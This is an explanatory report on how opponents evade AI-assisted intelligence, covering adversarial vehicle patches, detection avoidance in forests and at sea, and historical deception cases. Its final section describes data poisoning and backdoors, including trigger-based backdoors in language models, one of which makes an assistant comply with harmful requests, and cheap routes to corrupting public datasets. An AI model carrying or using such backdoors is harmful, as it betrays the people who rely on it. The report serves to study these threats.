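The optimised roof patch cut precision from 56% to 6%, but random colours alone cut it to 20%, accounting for 36 of the 50 percentage points lost. Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to the optimised pattern. Their other measure, the average score, supports this explanation better than precision does, since random colours lowered it by 29% and the optimised patch by 73%.

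In Du and colleagues' digital tests, random patches lowered the average score by 29% on the street and 51% in the car park. Their outdoor trial on real cars used only optimised patches, so some of its effect may have come simply from covering the roof.

In a newer study, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) made the same comparison for 11 models. They placed patches two metres wide on vehicles in computer-generated scenes and compared them with an ordinary cargo marking of the same size. They counted how often a model missed a vehicle it had found without a patch. The four detectors missed between 3% and 7% of vehicles with the optimised patches and between 1% and 5% with the ordinary marking. The optimised pattern never added more than 2.6 percentage points, and only about 2 against the detector whose internals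 the attackers knew.

These patches had to meet stricter conditions than Du and colleagues' patches. They could use only a limited set of colours, had to resemble a cargo marking, and had to work on vehicles that the program had not used to design them, viewed from directly overhead to 70 degrees off. The effect was larger on some of the other seven models, which label every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. The largest gain was 60 percentage points, but that model had found only 27% of the vehicles in the first place.

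### A physical test with 21 failures

Shrestha and colleagues also printed a patch, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without it. A small model photographed from nearby fills as many pixels as a full-size vehicle photographed from farther away, so the team could convert each distance into an equivalent height. In 21 pairs of photographs, the equivalent height fell within the range they had simulated, 19 to 63 metres. The detector found the vehicle in all of these photographs, with and without the patch.

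The true success rate could be above zero even though all 21 attempts failed. If the rate were *p*, the chance of 21 independent failures would be (1 − *p*)²¹. This falls to 5% when *p* is 0.133, so the researchers give 13.3% as an upper bound. The test therefore cannot rule out the 12.1% rate they expected from simulation.

The upper bound is probably too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions and photographs from the same position are not fully independent. If each position counted as one observation, the same calculation would give about 35%. The one success came from a photograph outside the simulated range, at the shortest distance. Shrestha and colleagues warn against citing their bound as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors, because a scale model does not reproduce the surface finish, the air between vehicle and camera, or the movement of an aircraft.

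They also cite two studies, one by Hartnett and colleagues and one by Woo and Lee, as independent findings of a similar gap between digital and physical results. But Woo and Lee's outdoor figures come from Du and colleagues, who presented them as a success, so counting the papers overstates the amount of independent evidence.

### Distance and resolution

Shrestha and colleagues express the loss of fine detail with distance as

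*ρ* = *Rg* / *s*

where *R* is the number of dots across the patch, *g* is the width of ground that one pixel covers, and *s* is the width of the patch. Their patch had 256 dots across 2 metres. With 5.6 centimetres of ground to a pixel, *ρ* is 256 × 0.056 / 2, or about 7, so each pixel averages a block about seven dots wide and seven high. Only the coarser parts of the design reach the model.

The roof patch that Du and colleagues used would be about 8 by 6 pixels in an aerial image at 15 centimetres per pixel. In a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel it would be about 4 by 3, which leaves little room for any pattern. Designers can prepare for some of this loss of detail by penalising fine speckle. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, strips designed without that penalty lowered the average score by 33%, strips with a moderate penalty by about 80%, and strips with a very heavy penalty,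 which were almost a single colour, by 47%.

In the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, one pixel-labelling model known to the attackers missed 69% of vehicles seen from 19 to 30 metres up, 18% from 30 to 40 metres, 7% from 40 to 50 metres and 4% from higher. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found a similar decline in the patch's effect at ground level. In phone footage of a printed patch, the detector's average precision rose from 60 to 85 as the distance grew from zero to nine metres. Height matters mainly because it affects pixel size, so a high-flying drone with a powerful zoom lens might record a patch as clearly as a low-flying drone without one.

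Detectors remain vulnerable to digital attack at long range. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) reports an attack that reduced YOLOv3's average precision on military and civilian vehicles 1 to 4.5 kilometres away by more than 95% in most tests. The attack added a faint pattern to the whole image after the camera had recorded it, so an attacker would need access to the camera or its output. The tests did not show whether the pattern would still work if it were printed and photographed from a distance.

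### Ink, light and viewing angle

Printing changes the colours that a pattern depends on. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) describes patches that reduced detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66 when researchers inserted them digitally, but only to 0.90 as printed stickers. Printing changed the values of 99% of a patch's pixels on average, and the recorded colours fluctuated from moment to moment even under controlled conditions. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* notes that many published patterns also need colours that are hard to produce with real pigments and textiles.

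Shrestha and colleagues measured this loss by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours, which came out on average 46% less vivid than requested. They then restricted the program to colours the printer could produce, which made the patches weaker against two of the four detectors but stronger against three of the six conventional pixel-labelling models. The particular hues mattered more than their vividness or number. Three random sets of colours, similar in number, lightness and vividness, produced success rates between 3.5% and 13.6% on the same model. An attacker who measures the printer's colours first can therefore avoid some of the loss, but cannot easily predict which colours will work against an unknown model.

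The effect of light is less consistent. Bright sun can wash out a pattern or produce glare, as it did on the Jeep in the Mojave, and in the phone test, stronger light also weakened the patch. On the street, Du and colleagues found a stronger effect in shade for the white car but almost no difference for the grey one. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the success rate was 17% in the morning, 12% at midday and 11% in the evening, so it varied much less than it did with height. Bad weather can help a vehicle escape detection even without a patch. Simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of light alone reduced the average precision of Woo and Lee's detector from 56 to 34.

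A flat patch also looks narrower as the camera moves away from directly overhead. At 70 degrees from the vertical, a roof looks about a third as deep as it does from above. In the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the success rate fell from 29% within 10 degrees of overhead to 4% between 40 and 50 degrees, and to zero beyond 60.

Covering the whole vehicle should reduce this problem. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a Peugeot 307 in printed matte film and photographed it outdoors from the ground and from a roof about two storeys up. The camouflage had a measurable effect on several detectors, but the effect was much weaker than in digital tests. The pattern was designed for a different car, so the team had to stretch and join its parts to fit the Peugeot, then enlarge it with image-sharpening software. They list this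 transfer as one cause of the weaker effect, along with outdoor conditions and the robustness of the detectors. An armed force with several types of vehicle would have to design a pattern for each type or accept a similar loss of effectiveness.

### One pattern for many views

A pattern that has to work in many situations is weaker than one designed for a single picture, even when neither is printed. Shrestha and colleagues chose 24 simulated images of pickup trucks from directly overhead. Their general-purpose printable patch made a model miss the vehicle in 10 of them, while printable patches designed separately for each image made it miss the vehicle in all 24. The general patch removed 3% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered, compared with 26% for the individual patches.

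Digital demonstrations on a single picture can therefore look far more impressive than anything an attacker could achieve outdoors. Du and colleagues may have done comparatively well because their patches had to work only in one street or one car park, for a camera at a roughly known height.

### Conditions that favour the attacker

Together, the trials suggest that a patch has the best chance of working against a detector the attacker knows, when the camera is close and almost overhead and the attacker has photographed the place beforehand. A guarded depot that low-flying drones regularly observe might come close to these conditions if the attacker had a copy of the detector, but a moving vehicle observed from unknown heights and angles would not.

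Other recent tests are more favourable to the attacker, but they took place at short range. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that printed patches kept a high success rate in road scenes. Patches designed using two detectors together also reduced the performance of detectors that had not been used in the design. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate for overhead and ground-level images, but this came from a projector test with few samples. Neither result shows what happens when a patch occupies a few pixels of a real aerial image.

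None of these trials used satellite images of a printed pattern, although Du and colleagues presented their work as relevant to satellite imagery. A single roof patch is unlikely to work at that range because it would occupy so few pixels. A pattern covering a large building or a field would occupy more, but these trials provide no evidence on whether it would work.

The trials also did not test detectors in military service. These might be easier to fool than research models if they were trained on few examples, or harder if their developers had included patches in the training data. None of the outdoor trials compared a patch with a net or a tarpaulin, which Hartnett and colleagues consider the proper standard for comparison. A net or tarpaulin could hide a vehicle from both human reviewers and detectors, and its user would not need to know anything about the model.

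## How do people change their behaviour when they know what a system looks for?

People who know what an observer looks for can change how they carry out a secret or forbidden activity so that the observer does not report it. A farmer can clear forest in smaller plots, and a captain can switch off a ship's transponder. Changed behaviour avoids most of the problems that weakened camouflage patterns outdoors, because it does not rely on a pattern that must still work when printed and seen from a distance or in bad light. The best measurements come from forests and fishing grounds, where researchers can compare several records of the same activity. Military cases are less well documented, and few involve AI.

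### When a change is worth its cost

The theory began with spam. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who can alter a message at a price, for example by adding harmless words. The adversary makes a change only if

*c*(*x*, *x′*) < *U*(missed) − *U*(caught)

Here *x* is the activity as the observer now sees it, *x′* is how it would look after the change, *c* is what the adversary loses by making the change, and *U* is the value of each outcome to the adversary. The spam filter adds up the evidence from each feature of the message. The adversary looks for the set of changes that brings the total below the threshold with the smallest loss, and leaves the message alone if even that loss would outweigh the gain, as when a spammer would have to rewrite an advertisement so heavily that it no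 longer sold anything.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applied the same reasoning to people who may not be breaking any rule, such as parents who fill an attic with unread books because a school's admissions model counts the books at home. In its model, acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a person will make a change that gets them accepted if it costs less than 2.

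Suppose a satellite system issues an alert for every continuous clearing larger than 25 hectares, and a landowner wants to clear 100. The owner can avoid an alert by clearing five plots of 20 hectares with strips of forest between them. If an alert leads to a $200,000 fine half the time, avoiding one saves $100,000 on average. The owner would therefore split the clearing if the extra tracks and fences cost $30,000. If they cost $120,000, the owner would have to risk the fine or leave the forest standing.

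Now suppose 100 such landowners, who would together have cleared 10,000 hectares, learn about the alerts and respond in different ways.

| Response | Landowners | Hectares cleared | Hectares in alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop clearing | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Split into plots of 20 hectares | 40 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Carry on as before | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 100 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The area in alerts falls by 90%, while the area cleared falls by 50%. The alerts have helped reduce clearing, but anyone who uses them to measure it will greatly overstate the decline. Hardt and colleagues connect this problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

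In both models, the adversary knows the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice, though each side can usually make a rough guess. Hardt and colleagues add that secrecy gives limited protection, because details leak and outsiders can learn a rule by watching its results. A truck crew learns this way when it sees which trucks the enemy strikes.

Perdomo and colleagues generalised the problem in 2020 under the name performative prediction. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the thing it predicts. When engineers retrain a model on the data people produce in response to it, people respond to the new model and the data change again. The process settles if it reaches a model that is the best available for the data its own use produces, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable. In the forest example, the agency might lower its threshold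 to 15 hectares, see owners move to plots of 12, and lower it again, until the plots were too small to farm or too small to tell from natural gaps in the trees. Some clearing could still go unreported then, so a stable model is not necessarily accurate. Strategic classification is a special case, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding even a locally best rule for it is computationally hard in general. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) concludes that institutions should expect to keep adjusting their models instead of searching for an equilibrium.

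### Smaller clearings under Brazil's satellite alerts

The 25-hectare threshold comes from DETER, a real system that Brazil's space research institute, INPE, introduced in 2004 to scan the Amazon for new clearings and alert the environmental authorities. Each pixel of its images covered 250 by 250 metres, or 6.25 hectares, so a 25-hectare clearing filled only four pixels. Experienced analysts interpret the images by eye, according to *Brazilian Amazon indigenous territories under deforestation pressure*, so DETER did not depend on AI.

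Clearings under 25 hectares grew from less than a quarter of the cleared area in 2002 to more than half in the early 2010s, according to *Deforestation Scale and Farm Size* (Assunção, Gandour and colleagues, 2015). Total clearing fell from more than 27,000 square kilometres in 2004 to about 4,500 in 2012, so the share of small clearings could have doubled while their area shrank. Half of the 2012 total is about 2,250 square kilometres, whereas even a fifth of the 2004 total would be about 5,400.

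A rising share of small clearings could mean that large landowners split their clearings to avoid alerts, or that they stopped clearing while small farmers carried on. To find out which, Assunção and colleagues matched clearings from 2002 to 2012 with the boundaries of 71,143 private properties in the states of Mato Grosso and Pará. Large landowners' share of all clearing should have fallen if they had stopped, but stayed about the same if they had split their clearings.

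| State | Large properties' share of clearing | Small properties' share of clearing | Share of area in clearings under 25 hectares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mato Grosso | about 70% throughout | under 10% throughout | under 15% until the mid-2000s, then rising |
| Pará | 60% → 40% | 15% → 40% | about 25%, nearly tripling in ten years |

In Mato Grosso, the same kinds of owner kept clearing land but in smaller pieces, as the evasion explanation predicts. In Pará, small farms came to account for a much larger share of the clearing. More than 60% of the area they cleared in 2002 was already in plots too small for DETER to detect, so many of their owners had no need to change anything. Some large landowners in Pará may also have split their clearings, but the figures cannot show how many.

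The study is also limited to registered properties, which contained less than a quarter of the clearing in each state by 2012, and people who planned to clear forest illegally had a reason not to register. It groups clearings into broad size classes, so it can't show whether they cluster just below 25 hectares, which would be stronger evidence of evasion than a general shift towards small clearings. The published version, *Property-level assessment of change in forest clearing patterns* (Pessoa, Gandour and colleagues, 2017), calls the evidence "suggestive — albeit not causal". Scientific American reported that big ranchers and loggers knew the satellites rarely detected small patches or anything under cloud, and were adapting their methods.

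Comparison with other countries weakens the case for evasion. *Pervasive Rise of Small-scale Deforestation in Amazonia* (Kalamandeen, Gloor and colleagues, 2018) compares 2001–2007 with 2008–2014, using one satellite dataset for the whole Amazon. Large clearings became much rarer. The number of clearings smaller than a hectare rose by about a third, but the increase was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16). Small clearings increased in almost every Amazonian country, including Bolivia, where monitoring and penalties were weaker than in Brazil. In the Guianas they peaked in 2012 along with the price of gold, which suggests mining as the cause. Kalamandeen and colleagues still think evasion may explain part of the change in Brazil.

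Clearings grew when enforcement weakened, as would be expected if fear of alerts had kept them small. The average clearing was 61% larger under President Bolsonaro than in the previous decade, according to a study by Ralph Trancoso described in Mongabay's *Large-scale deforesters emboldened under Brazil's Bolsonaro, data indicate* (2021). But people who no longer expect a penalty may also clear more land at once simply because they want more land. A plot of 20 hectares also no longer avoided an alert, because a new version of DETER had issued alerts for clearings as small as about three hectares since August 2015, according to Climate Policy Initiative's *Through DETER's Lens* (2021).

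### A measure that became a policing tool

INPE also runs an older system, PRODES, which measures clearing once a year using both automated and human interpretation. It publishes only clearings larger than 6.25 hectares. *Identification of Deforestation Areas in the Amazon Rainforest Using Change Detection Models* (2025) points out that a clearing growing in small steps can therefore stay out of the published figures for years and then appear all at once. In 2008 the government began to use PRODES to identify offenders and restrict credit in the worst-affected counties.

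*Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?* (Richards, Arima and colleagues, 2016) examined whether this made PRODES a worse measure. It compared PRODES with Global Forest Change, a worldwide map of tree loss that Brazil did not use for enforcement. From 2002 to 2008 the two gave similar averages, about 19,000 and 20,000 square kilometres a year. From 2009 to 2013 PRODES recorded about 5,000 a year and the global map about 10,000. The gap was widest in parts of Mato Grosso and Pará where land was valuable and many owners had hired mapping experts, who would have known which areas PRODES left out. Richards and colleagues estimate that PRODES missed nearly 9,000 square kilometres of clearing because landowners tried to avoid detection.

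The estimate is disputed. A reply also titled *Are Brazil deforesters avoiding detection?* (Bustamante, Valeriano and colleagues, 2017) calls the analysis biased and not very robust. *The Rights and Wrongs of Brazil's Forest Monitoring Systems* (Rajão, Moutinho and Soares, 2017) objects that the analysis ignores the government's other systems, including one for small plots. *Enforcement Evasion Highlights Need for Better Satellite‐Based Forest Governance* (Richards, Cohn and colleagues, 2017) stands by the conclusion that PRODES was capturing a declining share of deforestation.

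The data also give reasons for doubt. The two maps never recorded the same clearings, even when their totals matched. Over the whole period, the global map included 73% of the loss in PRODES, while PRODES included only 51% of the loss in the global map. Kalamandeen and colleagues found that the global map's figures rose steadily relative to PRODES, from 34% lower in 2001–2003 to 72% higher in 2012–2014, which looks less like a sudden response to a 2008 policy. The global map can also count fire damage as clearing. Fire records are consistent with its high losses in 2010 and 2012, but that could mean either that people cleared more forest or that more forest burned.

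Baragwanath and Shinde (2025), in *Beyond the Canopy*, used much finer data than earlier work, more than 180 billion satellite pixels, to re-examine the 2008 policy of blacklisting areas with heavy deforestation. They conclude that the dataset the government used both to enforce the policy and to judge it exaggerated the policy's success, partly because landowners switched to clearing smaller patches. More recently, alerts for degradation, in which a forest loses some but not all of its trees, rose by 44% from 2023 to 2024 while outright clearing fell. Agência FAPESP reports that fire caused about 66% of the degradation, so the rise is not clear evidence that people switched to a less visible kind of damage.

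The monitoring would be well worth having despite evasion on this scale. *DETERing Deforestation in the Amazon* (2021) describes DETER as central to a strategy under which clearing fell by nearly 85% in less than a decade. Even on the global map, annual losses after 2008 were about half their earlier level.

### Ships that stop broadcasting

Many ships carry an automatic identification system, or AIS, a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position to help prevent collisions. Satellites can receive the signals, so researchers and governments also use them to follow fishing fleets. This tracking depends on the crew's cooperation, because they can easily switch the transponder off.

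A ship's signal can drop out without anyone switching it off. Ford, Peel and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems*, list two other causes: too many ships transmitting in one area, and poor equipment on the ship or the receiver. To pick out the gaps that were probably deliberate, Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, wrote rules and applied them to 3.7 billion messages from fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019. They counted only gaps more than 50 nautical miles from shore and found over 55,000. About 6% of the vessels' activity was missing when gaps were counted in full, and about 3% when they were counted only up to two weeks.

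Welch and colleagues used machine learning to compare where vessels went dark with where they fished. Many gaps occurred near the edge of exclusive economic zones, the waters where a coastal state controls fishing, and more than 96% of those were next to a foreign country's zone. Gaps were also common where refrigerated cargo ships waited, perhaps to take on catches out of sight. One vessel, the *Oyang 77*, went dark nine times beside Argentina's zone before the coast guard caught it and the authorities charged it with fishing illegally inside it.

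Other gaps probably had nothing to do with evading the law. Tuna vessels often switched off AIS in waters with many pirates. Off Alaska, American trawlers disabled AIS although US authorities could still follow them through a separate tracking system, so they were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. Even a secret meeting at sea may be lawful. One fishing vessel switched off its own transponder and met a cargo ship to transfer its catch, which both ships had permission to do. The vessel had left on another transponder, attached to its gear, which revealed the meeting.

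Radar can find ships that send no AIS signal, because their metal hulls still reflect the pulse. Researchers compare the ships in a radar image with the AIS positions at that moment and count those without a match. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, estimated that ships without AIS accounted for about 35% of longline fishing north of Madagascar and 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, a global survey of radar images from 2017 to 2021, used deep learning to classify 23.1 million detections. It found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems, compared with 21–30% of other vessels.

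The 6% figure is the share of time that vessels with AIS spent hidden by deliberate gaps, whereas the 75% figure includes vessels that never broadcast, many of which may have no duty to. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding ships that should be broadcasting. It detects ships in radar images and estimates their tonnage, which determines whether they must carry a transponder. This narrows the list of suspects but does not show why a ship isn't broadcasting.

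A ship can also broadcast a false position, as tankers carrying sanctioned oil have done while loading elsewhere. This is harder to notice than a gap because the track looks complete. Radar can expose the false position if there is no ship there. However, in a survey that counts only unmatched ships, a ship with a false signal looks the same as one with no signal.

The captains were hiding from anyone who received their ships' signals, including pirates and rivals, and not necessarily from the machine learning that helped researchers find and explain the hidden ships. Brazilian landowners likewise faced a published size limit that people applied. An opponent of an AI intelligence system usually has to guess what its models respond to, so adapting was probably easier in these cases than it would be for most military opponents.

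### India's nuclear tests in 1998

In late 1995 American satellites photographed India's preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The US ambassador confronted the Indian government with the evidence, and the test did not take place. Indian engineers also learned from the confrontation which of their activities were visible from space.

When Indian engineers prepared for nuclear tests again in 1998, they changed how they worked. According to *Weapons of Peace*, a 2000 account by the Indian journalist Raj Chengappa, they did much of the work at night and returned heavy machinery to its usual place before morning, so that successive daytime pictures looked alike. They covered cables and shaped spoil heaps to resemble natural dunes. Visiting scientists wore army uniforms. India exploded three devices on 11 May, which surprised the US government, and two more on 13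 May.

Concealment only partly explains why American intelligence failed to foresee India's nuclear test. Press reports soon afterwards said that a satellite had recorded signs of the test hours beforehand, but that the responsible analysts were not on alert. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official American review, blamed a shared assumption that India's new government would behave as Washington would in its place. The governing party had openly promised to reconsider India's nuclear policy. The review also found weaknesses in human intelligence and in how agencies directed their satellites.

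People, not AI models, examined those images. A program that compared daytime images for changes might have had the same difficulty, because the engineers had removed many of the changes, but nobody has tested this.

### Hamas before 7 October 2023

Israel's barrier around Gaza had cameras, radars, underground sensors and remotely operated guns, and Israeli intelligence intercepted communications inside the territory. On 7 October 2023 Hamas still broke through in many places and sent several thousand people across. The official inquiries point more to a failure of human judgement than to excessive trust in technology and AI, which some commentators have blamed.

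In February 2025 the Israeli army published a summary of its findings on the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The army had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war, and expected at most a limited raid. It had obtained Hamas's plan for a large attack but treated it as unrealistic. The night before the attack, intelligence staff noticed that dozens of Israeli SIM cards had become active in Gaza. Senior officers discussed this and other signs but did not order a general alert, partly because similar signs had appeared before without an attack. In March 2025 the domestic security agency, Shin Bet, reported its own failures, including its handling of the attack plan.

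In press accounts, soldiers who watched the border cameras said they had reported unusual training near the fence for months. The New York Times reported in October 2023 that Israel's signals intelligence unit had stopped listening to Hamas fighters' handheld radios about a year earlier because it considered this a waste of effort. On the morning of the attack, small drones dropped explosives on cameras, communications towers and remotely operated guns. The planners had a good knowledge of where the sensors were.

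It is less certain how far Hamas deliberately shaped what Israel saw. Hamas held repeated exercises, some in the open, which may have made preparations near the fence seem routine. Israeli officials told the New York Times that they had overheard Hamas members say they wanted to avoid another war, and that investigators were examining whether the conversations were staged. Both the exercises and the conversations fit a campaign of deception, but the exercises were also clearly useful as training.

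An AI model trained on years of exercises and false alarms could come to score real preparations as normal, but this is an inference. The official summaries attribute the failure to officers' beliefs, and in the case of the SIM cards the technical system did detect the activity and people then decided what it meant.

### US Marines and a person detector

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, tells a story about Marines trying to evade a trained model. Engineers on a programme for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days teaching a detection system to recognise people while Marines walked around it. They then placed the system in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to approach from a distance and touch it without being detected.

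All eight Marines succeeded. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two moved under a cardboard box, and one walked up behind branches from a fir tree. The system had been trained on people walking upright, so the Marines deliberately caused a distribution shift by using movements and shapes that were absent from its training data.

Scharre's story is an anecdote from a DARPA official, with no published data. The model had learned from a few days of footage of the same small group, so a system with more varied training might have done much better. A human guard would have noticed a moving box at once. The story is still good evidence that people can find a model's gaps by guessing, at least when they have watched its training and, unlike soldiers under fire, can fail without being harmed.

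### What makes a feature hard to change

The inequality suggests that an observer should rely on features that are expensive to change relative to the evidence they provide. Dalvi and colleagues prove that an adversary will change nothing if every available change removes too little evidence for its price. Suppose a vehicle's score is 6 points above the detection threshold, and escaping detection is worth $300,000 to its owner. The owner would pay at most $50,000 per point. If the cheapest change costs $60,000 per point, the full disguise would cost at least $360,000, so the owner will not buy it.

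Some features are hard to change because the activity depends on them. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message with a link to malicious software. Without the link, the message may pass the filter, but it no longer does what the spammer wanted. Supply trucks are a similar feature, because missile crews depend on them. A transponder signal is a poor feature to rely on, because a ship can fish just as well without one.

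Physics limits other changes. A captain can switch off a transponder but cannot stop a steel hull from reflecting radar, and a crew cannot launch a ballistic missile without producing a plume of heat. Such signs sometimes appear too late to serve as a warning. India could hide the digging for its nuclear tests at Pokhran but not the shock wave from the largest explosion, which seismometers abroad recorded after the test was over.

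A change that is easy for one person may be hard to coordinate across a large group. If each participant has a 99% chance of hiding every sign of a plan, and their mistakes are independent, ten people all succeed about 90% of the time and a hundred people about 37% of the time. The fishing vessel that stopped broadcasting but left its gear broadcasting made this kind of mistake. Hamas reduced the risk by not telling most of its fighters about the attack until shortly before it began, but it could not hide the SIM cards, which had to become active before the fighters could use them.

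## Can opponents corrupt the data and text an AI system analyses?

Opponents already plant false text and images where AI systems may read them, and researchers have corrupted language models with as few as 250 documents. However, nobody has publicly documented a successful attack of this kind on a military system.

Opponents can falsify data directly, as well as changing their behaviour as the landowners and ship captains in the previous section mostly did. They can do this while a model is learning or once it is in use. Corrupting the training data changes the model, so it can make errors even when its later inputs are genuine. An opponent who falsifies data during use gives the model false inputs but doesn't change the model itself.

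### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means placing false or manipulated material in the data a model learns from. Suppose engineers train a detector on 10,000 labelled pictures of vehicles, and an opponent adds 500 pictures of missile launchers labelled "fuel tanker". Training adjusts the detector's weights to fit all the labels, including the false ones, so the detector becomes worse at recognising launchers. The engineers would probably notice this when they tested the detector on known launchers before using it.

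A backdoor is harder to notice. It is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes a model misbehave when a chosen trigger appears. In the same example, the opponent might label launchers as tankers only when an orange tarpaulin covers the cab. No other training picture contains such a tarpaulin, so the easiest way for the model to fit the false labels is to treat the tarpaulin as the sign of a tanker. The detector still finds ordinary launchers and passes its tests, unless a tester happens to include an orange tarpaulin. In wartime, the opponent's crews can cover their cabs with orange tarpaulins so that the detector reports their launchers as tankers.

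In 2017, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a traffic-sign detector on pictures in which stop signs with a small sticker were labelled as speed-limit signs. The detector then mistook a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note for a speed-limit sign.

Adversarial patches often lose their fine detail in print or at a distance. An opponent who plants a backdoor can avoid this by choosing a large, plain trigger that a distant camera will still record. But the opponent has to act long before the trigger is needed and get the false examples past the people who assemble the training data.

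### How many documents are enough?

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text from the web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

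The researchers trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred tokens (words or parts of words) of gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

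To check, they had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, and measured how unpredictable the results were. On their scale, a rise of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. The rise exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 documents, but the attack did not work with 100.

| Model size (Souly and colleagues) | Standard amount of training text | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
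|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. One plausible reason is that clean text never contains the trigger, so it does little to counter what the models learn from the poisoned documents.

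The same pattern appeared in two smaller experiments. In one, the researchers made a partly trained model switch from English to German when its input contained a trigger. In the other, they poisoned the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so that a trigger made the assistant comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

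ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* overstates the study by reporting that 250 documents can create a backdoor in a language model of any size. Souly and colleagues tested nothing larger than 13 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are probably far larger. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour that a user would notice immediately. An intelligence service would want something subtler, such as a model that leaves one missile brigade out of its summaries. The study does not show whether a more complicated behaviour would take more documents.

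It also leaves open whether a backdoor planted in web text would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Earlier research gives no clear answer. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated an attack from start to finish.

### Getting false examples into the training data

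Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 how an outsider could corrupt well-known public datasets. Some image collections are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. When the registration of a listed website lapses, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of one large collection for $60. Developers also train on copies of Wikipedia, which the site makes at predictable times. A false edit made just before a copy can survive in that copy even if a volunteer removes it from the website minutes later.

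Military detectors are harder to corrupt through their training data because much of it comes from military sensors, and outsiders cannot upload pictures to such a collection. Bharat Patel, who worked on Project Maven, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Data is the Hard Part* that much of the project's early data did not contain the targets it needed to find, so the team had to keep collecting more. For another model, his colleagues built a recording box and put it next to the sensor on a tank.

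However, an opponent can partly control what a sensor records. If an army parked convincing decoy launchers where enemy drones gathered training pictures, and the people labelling the pictures marked the decoys as real, false examples would enter the dataset without anyone breaking into it. Armed forces also use data they did not collect. Articles of War's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* describes the United States as particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign datasets.

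A military that uses a commercial language model is exposed to any tampering with the data it was trained on. Defense One (2024) reported a warning from researchers that models trained on web-scale data would expose military operations to poisoning, and quoted the US Navy's chief information officer, who did not recommend such models for operational use. The Pentagon has since adopted them widely. On 1 May 2026 it raised the number of AI suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Its strategy calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to check them for backdoors. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues that an adversary could therefore influence a classified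 model without entering a classified network.

### Generated images and forged documents

False pictures of war are much older than AI. Photographers in the First World War staged scenes, and one Australian picture of the Battle of Passchendaele has a doctored sky. Until recently, most propagandists had to stage a scene, edit a photograph or reuse an old one, and an investigator could often find the original. Meier (2025), in *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, a report for the Swiss defence procurement agency, explains that an image generator learns by removing random noise from pictures. It can then turn pure noise into a new picture, guided by a written description. There is no original to find, and one person can make a very large number of versions.

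Meier distinguishes images that serve as sensor output from images meant to influence people. A generated image can pass from one use to the other. For example, someone might post a fake photograph of a burning air base to alarm the public. An intelligence system might then collect it with other public posts, and a detector might mark the destroyed aircraft in it.

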